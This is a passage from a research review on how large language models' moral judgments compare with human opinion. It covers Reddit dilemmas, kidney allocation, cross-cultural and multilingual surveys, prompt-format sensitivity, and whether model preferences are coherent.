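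Two hypothetical baselines help to interpret these numbers. A model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by about 45 points on the most contested dilemmas and 5 on the least contested, for an average of about 25. A model that answered "acceptable" exactly half the time on every dilemma would also average about 25, with small errors on contested dilemmas and large ones elsewhere. OpenAI's models did no better on average than either baseline. Their errors across the five groups resemble those of the majority baseline, though their answers varied somewhat more. The larger gaps on contested dilemmas therefore do not mean that models judge hard cases badly.

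Differences in age and gender between Reddit users and the people whose writing shaped the models don't seem to explain the gap. A model told to answer as Reddit users of particular ages and genders still showed a gap of 27 to 29 points.

#### The values behind the verdicts

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. An existing program extracted the values mentioned in each explanation, producing 3,783 different expressions. Many, such as "emotional well-being of Michael", were too specific to compare. Software grouped similar expressions into 73 clusters, but these were not very coherent. GPT-4o-mini then named the clusters and moved expressions that did not fit. Finally, five people reviewed and merged the clusters, and four of them arrived at the same list of 60 values.

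The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists, but their frequencies differed. Autonomy, for example, accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People mentioned values such as inclusivity, convenience and communication more often than the models did.

This result probably exaggerates the difference in moral outlook, because the list includes near-synonyms such as "welfare" and "well-being", or "care" and "nurturing". If 30 people express one concern in several ways and a model always uses the same word, the people will appear to hold more values. The contrast was also milder within a single dilemma. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46 on a scale where 0 means every mention is of one value and 1 means mentions are spread evenly.

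#### A remedy

To widen the range, the team developed Dynamic Moral Profiling. They counted how often people mentioned each value and estimated how those frequencies varied by topic. For every human judgment of a dilemma, they drew a random profile that gave weight to a few values, with common values more likely to appear. The model judged the dilemma according to that profile, so different profiles could lead to different verdicts.

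With the profiles, the average gap fell from 22 points for the pooled models to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most contested dilemmas. The top ten values' share of mentions dropped from 81.6% to 51.3%. A machine that answered "acceptable" half the time would also be off by only about 5 points on the contested dilemmas, so the overall figure of 8 is better evidence that the profiles helped. Profiles built from the six broad concerns of a version of Moral Foundations Theory brought no improvement, which suggests that the more detailed values matter.

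The method worked less well on 300 new dilemmas, where the gap fell from 24 points to 11. Its results also depend on a setting that controls how far each topic can depart from the overall frequencies, and other values of that setting left gaps of 12 to 18 points. Because the profiles come from Reddit users' explanations, the method reproduces the spread of opinion on one English-language forum, and applying it to a different population would require data from that population.

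### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on kidney choices from three earlier human studies. They presented the work at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026.

The patients in fourteen pairs from McElfresh and colleagues differed in age, daily drinks before diagnosis, number of dependents, or several of these. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the more popular choice. The models' answers were far more uniform, with 0.2% to 6.2% departing from the model's own usual choice, depending on the model. Like people, the models mostly favored younger patients and lighter drinkers. People also favored patients with more dependents, but when only that attribute differed, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer in 65%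 to 92% of its answers.

The models diverged more when attributes conflicted. In the study used for this test, 289 people compared eight patients who varied in age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or frequent) and health (otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer). People generally put age before drinking, but they might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank frequently and had had cancer. Many of the models put drinking first. Some chose based on a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the one who drank less.

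These priorities were not always stable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when the earlier pairs remained in the conversation, but age before drinking when each pair was presented separately. In the 14 pairs, describing Patient B before Patient A changed Claude's preference in 36% of cases but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A model can therefore give nearly the same answer 60 times in a row and still reverse it after an irrelevant change to the prompt.

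The third set of pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues and added attributes such as past crimes, time on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. When over 90% of people agreed, the models agreed with them. On contested pairs, most models often chose the patient the majority had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years gained and the hours a patient could work afterward, and less to waiting time. But the majority on a contested pair can be as small as 53%, so a model that disagrees with it may still agree with nearly half of the people.

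#### The option of not deciding

When Dickerson and colleagues let the models flip a coin to decide which patient got a kidney, the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin most often, but still much less often than people. The team then replaced the coin with other ways of declining to choose, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". These changed how often Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined, but indecision remained rare. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), a news report from Penn State, Hosseini suggests that people may be indecisive because they do not want to be the ones deciding the outcome. The models may lack that reluctance, or their training may have rewarded definite answers.

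The researchers also fine-tuned four open models, training them further on a small set of examples from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs. The models trained on each person's first 30 answers and then predicted the last ten. The best model, Qwen3 14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy when people had to choose, and from 45% to 66% when they could flip a coin instead. A simple decision tree, which has no knowledge of language, did about as well. Accuracy near 100% was not possible because people disagree about the same patients.

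After fine-tuning, the models did flip coins, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had chosen a patient. If people flip coins in about 30% of their answers, as they did in McElfresh's smaller study, a model that placed its coin flips at random would be wrong about 70% of the time. The models had therefore learned that people are sometimes indecisive, but were little better than chance at predicting when.

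### The effect of post-training

Post-training appears to be one cause of the narrow range of answers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared pretrained text predictors with the assistants built from them. The text predictors matched human behavior better in almost every comparison, and in the Qwen family the difference grew from one generation to the next. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reviews evidence that common training methods concentrate a model's answers on a single viewpoint and make other viewpoints harder to bring out with a prompt.

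Other kinds of post-training can avoid this. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tested a method designed to preserve variety, mostly on human response data. The method matched the distributions better than the pretrained model did in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10, and worse in one. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model on the proportions of Americans who chose each answer in opinion polls. On questions outside the training data, its earth mover's distance from the public was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across all the questions. Applying one well-chosen temperature to every question reduced the original model's distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the public's answers in advance. Fine-tuning does not need the answers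 to new questions, but it can have side effects. The same model lost some of its creative ability when Jo trained it on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*.

### Reproducing disagreement, reporting it or taking a position

Whether a narrow range of answers is a fault depends on what the model is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes models that give each answer about as often as a population does from models that present the full range of reasonable answers. A model could also defend a single view.

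A model that stands in for survey respondents has to reproduce their disagreement. The argument for also doing so in advice or decisions is that one model answers many people. If a million people described the same family quarrel to a million friends, they would hear a range of opinions, but a model that always sided with the majority would give them all the same answer. Dickerson and colleagues make a similar argument in response to the objection that one model is not a population. They argue that because many people query the same system, its answers as a whole should reflect human judgment as a whole. But each person sees only one answer. If opinion were split 60–40, four in ten people would receive the minority's verdict by chance, without learning that people disagree. Two patients with identical records could receive opposite decisions. A model that accurately reproduced the public's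 opinions would also reproduce its prejudices.

A model can avoid this problem by reporting how people disagree, provided that it can estimate that disagreement well. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ratings with those of 727 Americans on 144 moral scenarios, half of them newly written. The models' ratings tracked people's averages closely even on the new scenarios, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. Asking a model for its own rating 500 times produced a spread of answers that poorly matched the spread of people's ratings. Asking it to estimate that spread directly generally worked better, though the best wording differed between models. A model can therefore have information about disagreement that its repeated answers do not reveal.

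GPT-5's predictions of how much people would disagree correlated only moderately with their actual disagreement (about 0.5), and its stated confidence was almost unrelated to its errors about the average rating. Percentages also leave out people's reasons, which may be more useful to someone facing a difficult decision. Russo and colleagues combined several value profiles to produce answers that covered a range of views. A hundred participants found these answers somewhat more pluralistic than ordinary ones (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but preferred them only 51.6% of the time.

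The case for training a model to take positions is that popularity does not make a moral view correct, and that a person who must act needs more than a list of opinions. Consistency also matters in decisions about other people. A hospital, for example, would not want its policy to vary at random because the public is divided. But a company that trains a widely used model to take positions gains influence over millions of private decisions. Including opposing views and the reasons for them in the model's answers can limit this influence.

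The same result can be a failure for one of these purposes and harmless for another:

| Result | Reproducing disagreement | Reporting disagreement | Taking a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same verdict every time | Failure | Failure only if the answer hides the disagreement | Not a failure |
| Ten values make up 81.6% of mentions | Failure | Failure if important reasons are missing | Failure only if the missing reasons bear on the case |
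| Almost no coin flips | Failure | Failure if the model presents a close choice as clear | Failure only if neither patient has a stronger claim |
| Preference for patients with fewer dependents | Failure | Not a failure if the report is accurate | Depends on whether the preference is justified |
| Choice changes when the patients swap places | May go unnoticed | Failure if the reported proportions change too | Failure |

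Most of the evidence concerns whether models' answers reproduce the spread of human opinion. Russo and colleagues' prompts required a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, and Dickerson and colleagues' required a choice of patient or an explicit refusal to choose. Neither format gave a model much opportunity to describe how people disagree, so the results do not show that it would omit the disagreement in an ordinary conversation. Measuring only the spread of answers can also give a defective model a good score. If a model always picks the patient listed first and the order is random, its answers will split about 50–50, which closely matches an evenly divided public.

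## Agreement across cultures and languages

Most of the people in the comparisons so far were Americans or users of English-language websites. A model that matched them perfectly could still differ greatly from people in Jordan or Vietnam. Researchers who compare models with people in many countries study whose values a model expresses when no country is mentioned, whether it can describe the values of a named country, and whether its own judgments change with the language of the question. For example, a model might call divorce acceptable, correctly report that most people in some country disagree, and still call it acceptable when someone from that country asks in their own language.

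### Whose values a model expresses by default

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen questions from the World Values Survey. The prompt listed the survey's options, named no country, and ended with an unfinished sentence that the model completed with its choice. They repeated each question many times, matching the number of people who had answered it in each country, so they could compare how often the model and people chose each option.

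They compared the two sets of shares using the Jensen–Shannon measure, which is based on how far each set is from the average of the two. In its usual form, the measure is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the model and the people never choose the same option. If a country splits evenly on whether most people can be trusted and a model always answers that they can, the measure is 0.31. They averaged the results over all the questions to get one figure for each model and country.

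The team then ranked the countries by their closeness to each model and compared this ranking with five others, one for each letter of WEIRD: a standard classification of Western countries, average years of schooling, industrial competitiveness, income per person and political rights. They measured the match between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For GPT-3.5, the correlation between closeness and political rights was 0.42. This means that, ignoring ties, the more democratic of two randomly chosen countries is also closer to the model about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

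The table shows two of the five correlations, together with the share of each model's answers that conflicted with human rights documents.

| Model | Correlation with being Western | Correlation with political rights | Conflicts with the Universal Declaration | Conflicts with the Southeast Asian declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
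| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

All five models were closer to WEIRD countries, but only moderately. The correlations with income and industry were weak, between 0.11 and 0.18. Zhou and colleagues point out that academic research also leans toward WEIRD countries. At CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction, the countries that papers draw their participants from correlate more strongly with all five indicators than GPT-3.5's answers do.

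Some of the measured similarity has little to do with values. One question was how often the police or military interfere with people's private lives in the respondent's neighborhood. GPT-3.5 answered "not at all", as did 77% of people in Singapore, and this counted as similarity to Singapore. But GPT-3.5 has no neighborhood to describe, and the Kenyans who answered differently may have been reporting conditions in theirs rather than expressing different values.

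#### Is closeness to WEIRD countries a fault?

GPT-3.5 also answered that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents gave the same answer, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. Making the model's answers to this question more like Tajikistan's would make it more representative of the world, but few people would consider that an improvement.

To test whether this conflict is general, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM to check whether each survey answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models flagged it. They conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights, especially on gender and equality.

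Their figures support this only loosely. BLOOM had the most violations of the Universal Declaration and GPT-4 the fewest, but GPT-3.5 and Qwen both had a rate of about 14%, although GPT-3.5 was more WEIRD. GPT-3.5 did worst under the Southeast Asian declaration. GPT-4 may have benefited from being one of the judges of its own answers. The judges also disagreed with the final human classification in 9% of a sample of 150 answers, while the largest gap between models on the Universal Declaration was under four points. Many of the disputed cases involved questions that people disagree about too, such as whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbors violates anyone's rights. BLOOM is also older and weaker than GPT-4, so some of its objectionable answers may come from confusion. The example of Tajikistan is more persuasive than the statistics because it shows that the average opinion in a survey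 can be wrong.

### Describing other populations

Models can be tested on how well they predict what people in different countries believe, whatever values they express themselves. In the study of small, old models described earlier, the models treated countries as much more alike than they are. Mohammadi and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to sentences that named a country and called an act right or wrong. For each act, they calculated the variance of the countries' scores (the average squared distance from the mean), which grows as countries disagree more. Across the World Values Survey topics, the variance was 0.075 in the survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the five models. For sex before marriage, the most divisive topic, it was 0.219 in the survey and 0.001 in BLOOM.

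The exact size of this gap means little, because a difference in probability between two sentences is not in the same units as a survey rating. But the models also failed to identify the topics on which countries disagree most. The variances of their scores had a slightly negative correlation with those of the survey responses, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. When the models had to complete a sentence stating whether two countries' judgments on a topic were similar, they were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. The largest of these models had 774 million parameters and GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

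*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with about 20 models, some much larger and more recent. Both studies also used a 2013 Pew survey in which people in 39 countries said whether eight things, including drinking alcohol and using contraceptives, were morally acceptable. The table gives some of the correlations between the models' scores and the countries' average answers.

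| Model | Parameters | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 117 million | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Falcon Instruct | 40 billion | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct | 70 billion | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Qwen | 72 billion | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not public | 0.54 | 0.57 |
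| GPT-4o | Not public | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Size alone did not help. Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, did far better than models eight times as large, and the smallest GPT-2 did better than the largest. Training a model to follow instructions seems to have helped with Gemma and Falcon, but Llama 3.3 also had this training and scored close to zero.

OpenAI's models look best on the World Values Survey, but the team scored them differently. For the open models, they compared the probabilities of paired sentences, as before. OpenAI's interface did not provide those probabilities, so they asked its models for a number between −1 (always wrong) and 1 (always justifiable). This change of method may explain much of the difference in results. Llama 3.3 did worse than a version of GPT-2 with one six-hundredth of its parameters, probably because sentence probabilities are a poor measure of what a model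 has learned about the world's morals. The error on stealing also suggests this. Averaged over all the models, it was 0.84 on the scale from −1 to 1, one of the largest for any topic, although stealing is among the acts on which countries agree most.

The correlations also pool all countries and all topics. A model that reproduced only the worldwide tendency to condemn theft more than divorce would get a positive correlation, even if it captured no differences between countries. Even the correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 are therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish the views of people in different countries, such as Nigeria and Norway.

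#### Errors about whole nations

*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing models' estimates of moral values in 48 nations with the answers of 90,802 people. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, led the revision that gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire its six concerns. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers asked several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer a questionnaire on those six concerns. They asked each question ten times, collected 103,680 responses, and weighted the human answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

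The models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia care about morality overall, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, the models overestimated care in particular and underestimated purity.

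The models still misjudged non-Western populations when the team varied the tests. The team ran similar tests with Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. They also gathered new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and put the questions to the models in Arabic, Urdu, Spanish and other local languages. Finally, they switched to a different theory, which treats morality as a set of strategies for cooperation, and used data from 63 countries.

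Atari compares these errors to stereotypes, since people also misjudge the morals of groups they know little about. A simpler mechanism could produce part of the pattern. If people outside the West score higher on the questionnaire, a model that gave nearly the same answers for every country would overestimate Western scores and underestimate the rest, even if it had no stereotypes about particular groups such as Moroccans. Mohammadi's small models flattened the differences between countries in this way. Response habits may also contribute, since people in some places choose the ends of a rating scale more readily than others do, and a model that fails to predict this will seem to have misjudged their morals.

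Either way, the estimates are not a safe substitute for asking people. Zewail draws this conclusion for social scientists in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026). It qualifies the high correlations with American participants described earlier, because a researcher who checked a model on Americans and then used it to simulate Moroccans would be relying on it where its errors are largest.

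### Changing the language

A model learns Danish mostly from text written by Danes, so one might expect its answers to questions in Danish to reflect Danish values. If so, models would become more culturally varied as they learned more languages, without extra work from developers.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) put the same moral questions to 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models had 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the current version of the study includes Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026. The researchers translated three sets of questions, two from English and one from Chinese, along with the original human judgments. A fourth set, UniMoral, has separate judgments from speakers of each of the six languages, so a model's answer in Hindi is scored against the majority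 judgment of Hindi speakers.

The models' moral judgments changed considerably with the language, but they did not move toward the views of its speakers. On UniMoral, where 1 means perfect agreement with speakers of the language, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the questions from China, they agreed with the Chinese annotators slightly more often when answering in Russian or English than in Chinese.

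The low scores in Hindi and Arabic don't necessarily mean that the models applied foreign values. The measure, weighted F1, averages how well a model identifies each possible answer. If people's verdicts split evenly between "permissible" and "not permissible", a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33, about what these models scored in Hindi. Some of them may understand Hindi badly or lean toward one answer in it.

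Farid and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B rate how much the explanations Qwen-3.5-27B, the most accurate model, gave for its verdicts drew on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarian reasoning, which weighs consequences, had the largest share in every language except Hindi, ranging from 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, duty had the largest share, at 0.38. The share for divine command never exceeded 0.03, even in Arabic. The explanations also followed much the same steps in each language, usually identifying the problem and then applying a principle to it.

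Similar reasoning can lead to different verdicts because "utilitarian" is a broad label. Two people who both weigh consequences can disagree about whether a lie will do more harm than good. Farid and colleagues tested whether words associated with a more specific moral concern, such as care, predicted the verdict. In four of the six languages, care-related words predicted that a model would permit an act on the translated questions, but they did not predict this in any language on UniMoral. The evidence about frameworks is narrower than the evidence about verdicts because it comes from one model's explanations, and the expert who checked the ratings looked at only 40, all in English or Hindi.

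#### One model in the languages of the world

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared GPT-4o-mini with national populations using the wording from each country's survey. They took 13 questions on whether acts are justifiable from the World Values Survey and its European sister survey. They asked the model each question ten times in every language used for the interviews and averaged the answers. For countries surveyed in several languages, they weighted each language's average by its share of the interviews. Canada's score, for example, is weighted 77% to the English average and 23% to the French.

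They then calculated how far apart each pair of countries was in the surveys and in the model's answers. The distance is the square root of the average squared gap across the questions. If two countries' averages differ by 1, 1 and 4 points on three questions, the average gap is 2 but the distance is about 2.4, because squaring gives extra weight to large gaps.

The model's answers varied between languages. They agreed best with the surveys in English-speaking and Western European countries, and they differed less between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries than the survey responses did. The gap narrowed mainly on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the answers in all languages stayed near the range of WEIRD countries. One passage of the paper describes these answers as more restrictive than local opinion outside the West, but the rest of the analysis implies that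 they are more permissive, since people in WEIRD countries accept these acts more than people elsewhere do.

However, the model condemned tax evasion, bribery and fare dodging almost absolutely in every language, and more strongly than people do. On political violence, which people nearly everywhere reject, its answers were often in the middle of the scale and varied more between countries than people's did. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model may have interpreted the term differently in different languages.

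The study's design creates some of the convergence. The model's answers depend only on the language of the question, so Mexico and Argentina receive identical scores, and Kenya, where 86% of the interviews were in English, scores almost the same as Britain. No model could tell these countries apart without knowing where the question came from. But the design cannot explain why the answers in Arabic or Indonesian were close to Western ones on divorce.

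#### Language skill and local values

GPT-4o-mini may have lacked skill in some of the languages. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language come closer to the values of the people who speak it. They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying a group of random people on a topic and write down their answers, rather than give its own opinion. The prompts didn't mention a country, so the language was the only clue to who these people were. Another model labeled each imagined answer as for or against, and the researchers correlated the shares in favor with those in real surveys.

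Better language skills were associated with closer agreement with the public in all four languages for Gemma. For OpenAI's models this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models agreed less with the public. Even the strongest correlations were only about 0.4. A model can also write fluent Dutch and still portray Dutch people as thinking like Americans. Five of the six models were closer to American than to local values in Dutch, as were three in Danish, but none were in Portuguese.

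The strongest predictor of agreement was the model's consistency, meaning how similar its imagined surveys were when the researchers repeated a topic. This is partly because a score that varies randomly between attempts cannot correlate strongly with anything. The models were less consistent than resampled human survey data in every language, especially outside English, so some of the apparent cultural gap is noise.

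#### The Moral Machine in ten languages

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, gave several models 6,500 Moral Machine dilemmas in the website's ten languages. Each model's preferences changed with the language and differed from people's. However, all the Llama 2 models refused to choose, and across all models 38% of the Arabic sessions were unusable, compared with 1% of the English ones. The study therefore has much less complete data for some languages than for others.

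Vida and colleagues also found that almost all the models, and Llama 3 in particular, departed greatly from human values, for instance by saving fewer people instead of more. Ahmad and Takemoto, by contrast, found Llama 3 fairly close to people in English. The instructions may explain the difference. Vida and colleagues told each model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose one of two scenarios, each describing who would be hit. In their example, Llama 3 chose to run over an old man, two executives, a boy and a cat instead of a dog. A model with ordinary preferences would give this answer if it took "choose" to mean "choose whom to save".

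In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire to four models in eight languages. Vicario and colleagues cite this work among studies in which agreement with people was inconsistent outside English and other well-represented languages. They also cite a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, which used trolley problems in many languages, as evidence that agreement is generally weak.

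### How much depends on the design

One ambiguous instruction can reverse a model's apparent morals, and other details of a study might matter too. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that many findings about models and cultures result from such details. Their simplest demonstration uses 180 opinion questions, each with four ordered answers, from surveys conducted in 15 countries.

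They first rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, so that adjacent answers were 0.33 apart. The standard deviation of the countries' averages was 0.114, about a third of that distance. They then put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, with temperature set to 0 to minimize randomness. The researchers varied the format of the questions without changing their meaning. They listed the options in both orders, such as from "very important" to "not at all important" and the reverse, and had the models reply with either the number of an option or its words.

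Finally, they compared each model's answers between the versions. All five models changed their answers significantly, and the average change was often larger than 0.114. A model can shift by that much by moving just one step in the same direction on a third of the questions. If a model falls between two countries that are 0.1 apart, reversing the order of the options could change which country's values a researcher reports it as having.

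The demonstration compares the effect of format on models with the difference between countries, but not with the effect of format on people, whose answers can also depend on the order of options. It therefore shows that the effect of format can outweigh cultural differences in a survey of models, but not that models are less stable than human respondents.

Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from particular countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt they optimized on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94. They conclude that another country's population is a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate that country. But each country's figure is an average over many people, while a model at temperature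 0 picks a single option. A real Brazilian's answers would also be further from the Brazilian average than the Japanese average is. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 is more informative, because it shows how much conclusions about models' cultural knowledge can depend on the prompt.

In another test, they grouped countries by one or two cultural traits, such as individualism, and found that the groups barely resembled those based on all six traits measured. This was true of both real countries and models imitating them. A model that agrees with Germans about trust may therefore disagree with them about divorce, just as people in a neighboring country might.

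The objection from Khan and colleagues weakens some of the findings much more than others, and they do not claim that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. It is most serious for small differences between models. Zhou and colleagues used one fixed prompt, and a different one could easily reorder GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose correlations with being Western were 0.28 and 0.25, or the rates of human rights violations, which differed by less than four points. Mohammadi's ranking of OpenAI's models above the open ones is unsupported because the two groups answered different questions. Llama 3's supposed preference for saving fewer people is also unsupported.

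The lean toward WEIRD populations is better supported. Zhou and colleagues asked models for their own answers in one fixed format, Vicario and colleagues asked in dozens of languages, and Zewail and colleagues used a different questionnaire and asked for predictions about other people. The format of a study could bias a model's answers toward any country, but it is unlikely to have biased them toward the West in all three designs. Zewail and colleagues' result also held for other companies' models and under a second theory of morality. But most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's models of 2022 to 2024, and models from 2026 may lean less, or differently.

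Farid's finding that verdicts change with language probably also holds. The gap between 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi is large, and the model did well in English on questions from three different origins. It is less certain that the gap reflects a difference in values, because a poor command of Hindi would also produce it. The finding about utilitarian reasoning comes from explanations that the model wrote freely, so it does not depend on the order of options. It still needs repeating with more models and with human readers in all six languages.

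Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their designs before collecting data, as many psychologists now do, and try to overturn their own results by changing the format. For a survey of this kind, reversing the options requires only a second run.

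## Whether models have coherent preferences

Besides comparing a model's answers with people's, researchers check whether the answers are consistent with one another. Suppose a model judges lying worse than stealing, stealing worse than breaking a promise, and breaking a promise worse than lying. Each answer may match the majority's, but together they don't identify which of the three is worst, so the model has no judgment on that question to compare with people's.

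Decision theorists call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If preferences over a list of outcomes meet both conditions, a researcher can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money by paying a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, which leaves it with what it had at the start.

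Coherence is a separate question from resemblance to people. A model that ranked outcomes only by the number of paperclips in them would be coherent but share nobody's values. A model can also match majority opinion and be incoherent, as Condorcet's 1785 voting paradox shows. Suppose a third of a population ranks three policies A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have circular preferences, even though each person's preferences are coherent.

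### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' choices fit a single ranking. It used 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Each question presented two of these descriptions, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B". The study covered 18 open and five proprietary models, from small versions of Qwen and Llama to GPT-4o.

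The team asked each question several times, usually ten, and swapped the order of the outcomes. If a model picked one outcome in 70% of its answers, they recorded a 70% preference for it. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some pairs. They began with random pairs, then concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in utility and had rarely come up.

To turn these percentages into utilities, they used a statistical model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927. It treats an outcome's utility as a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ² that reflects its width. A choice between *x* and *y* works as if the chooser drew one number from each curve and took the outcome with the higher number. The probability of choosing *x* is then

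P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference between the means is 1, and the variances add up to 1, whose square root is also 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the chooser picks *x* about 84% of the time. If both variances were 2, the curves would overlap more and the figure would fall to about 69%.

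Software finds the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded percentages. Because the percentages reflect how strong each preference is, the fitted utilities measure how much more a model prefers one outcome to another, as well as how it ranks them. The team then checked how often the utilities predicted which outcome a model would choose more often.

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more coherent with scale. Their main measure of scale was a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. More capable models were more decisive and gave more consistent answers when the same comparison appeared in different forms. Cycles also became rarer, occurring in under 1% of triples of outcomes for the largest models, compared with the 25% that random choice between each pair would produce. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately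 than those of smaller ones.

In larger models, a gamble's fitted utility was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, as decision theory prescribes. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of getting $100 should have a utility of 1. Larger models were closer to this average even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be an average over the possible candidates, weighted by their chances.

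Finally, the team looked for utilities inside the models using linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes to predict an outcome's utility while the model processed a description of that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes' predictions accounted for choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Information about an outcome's utility is therefore present before the model compares outcomes, though the probes cannot show that the model uses this information to choose.

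Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in models "in a meaningful sense". The evidence for a consistent ranking is strong, but the ranking may not be the model's own, since a model that always answered as it expected most people to answer could also produce few cycles and a good fit. The range of outcomes also makes consistency easier to achieve, because almost any sensible ranking puts a fall in world poverty above an asteroid strike.

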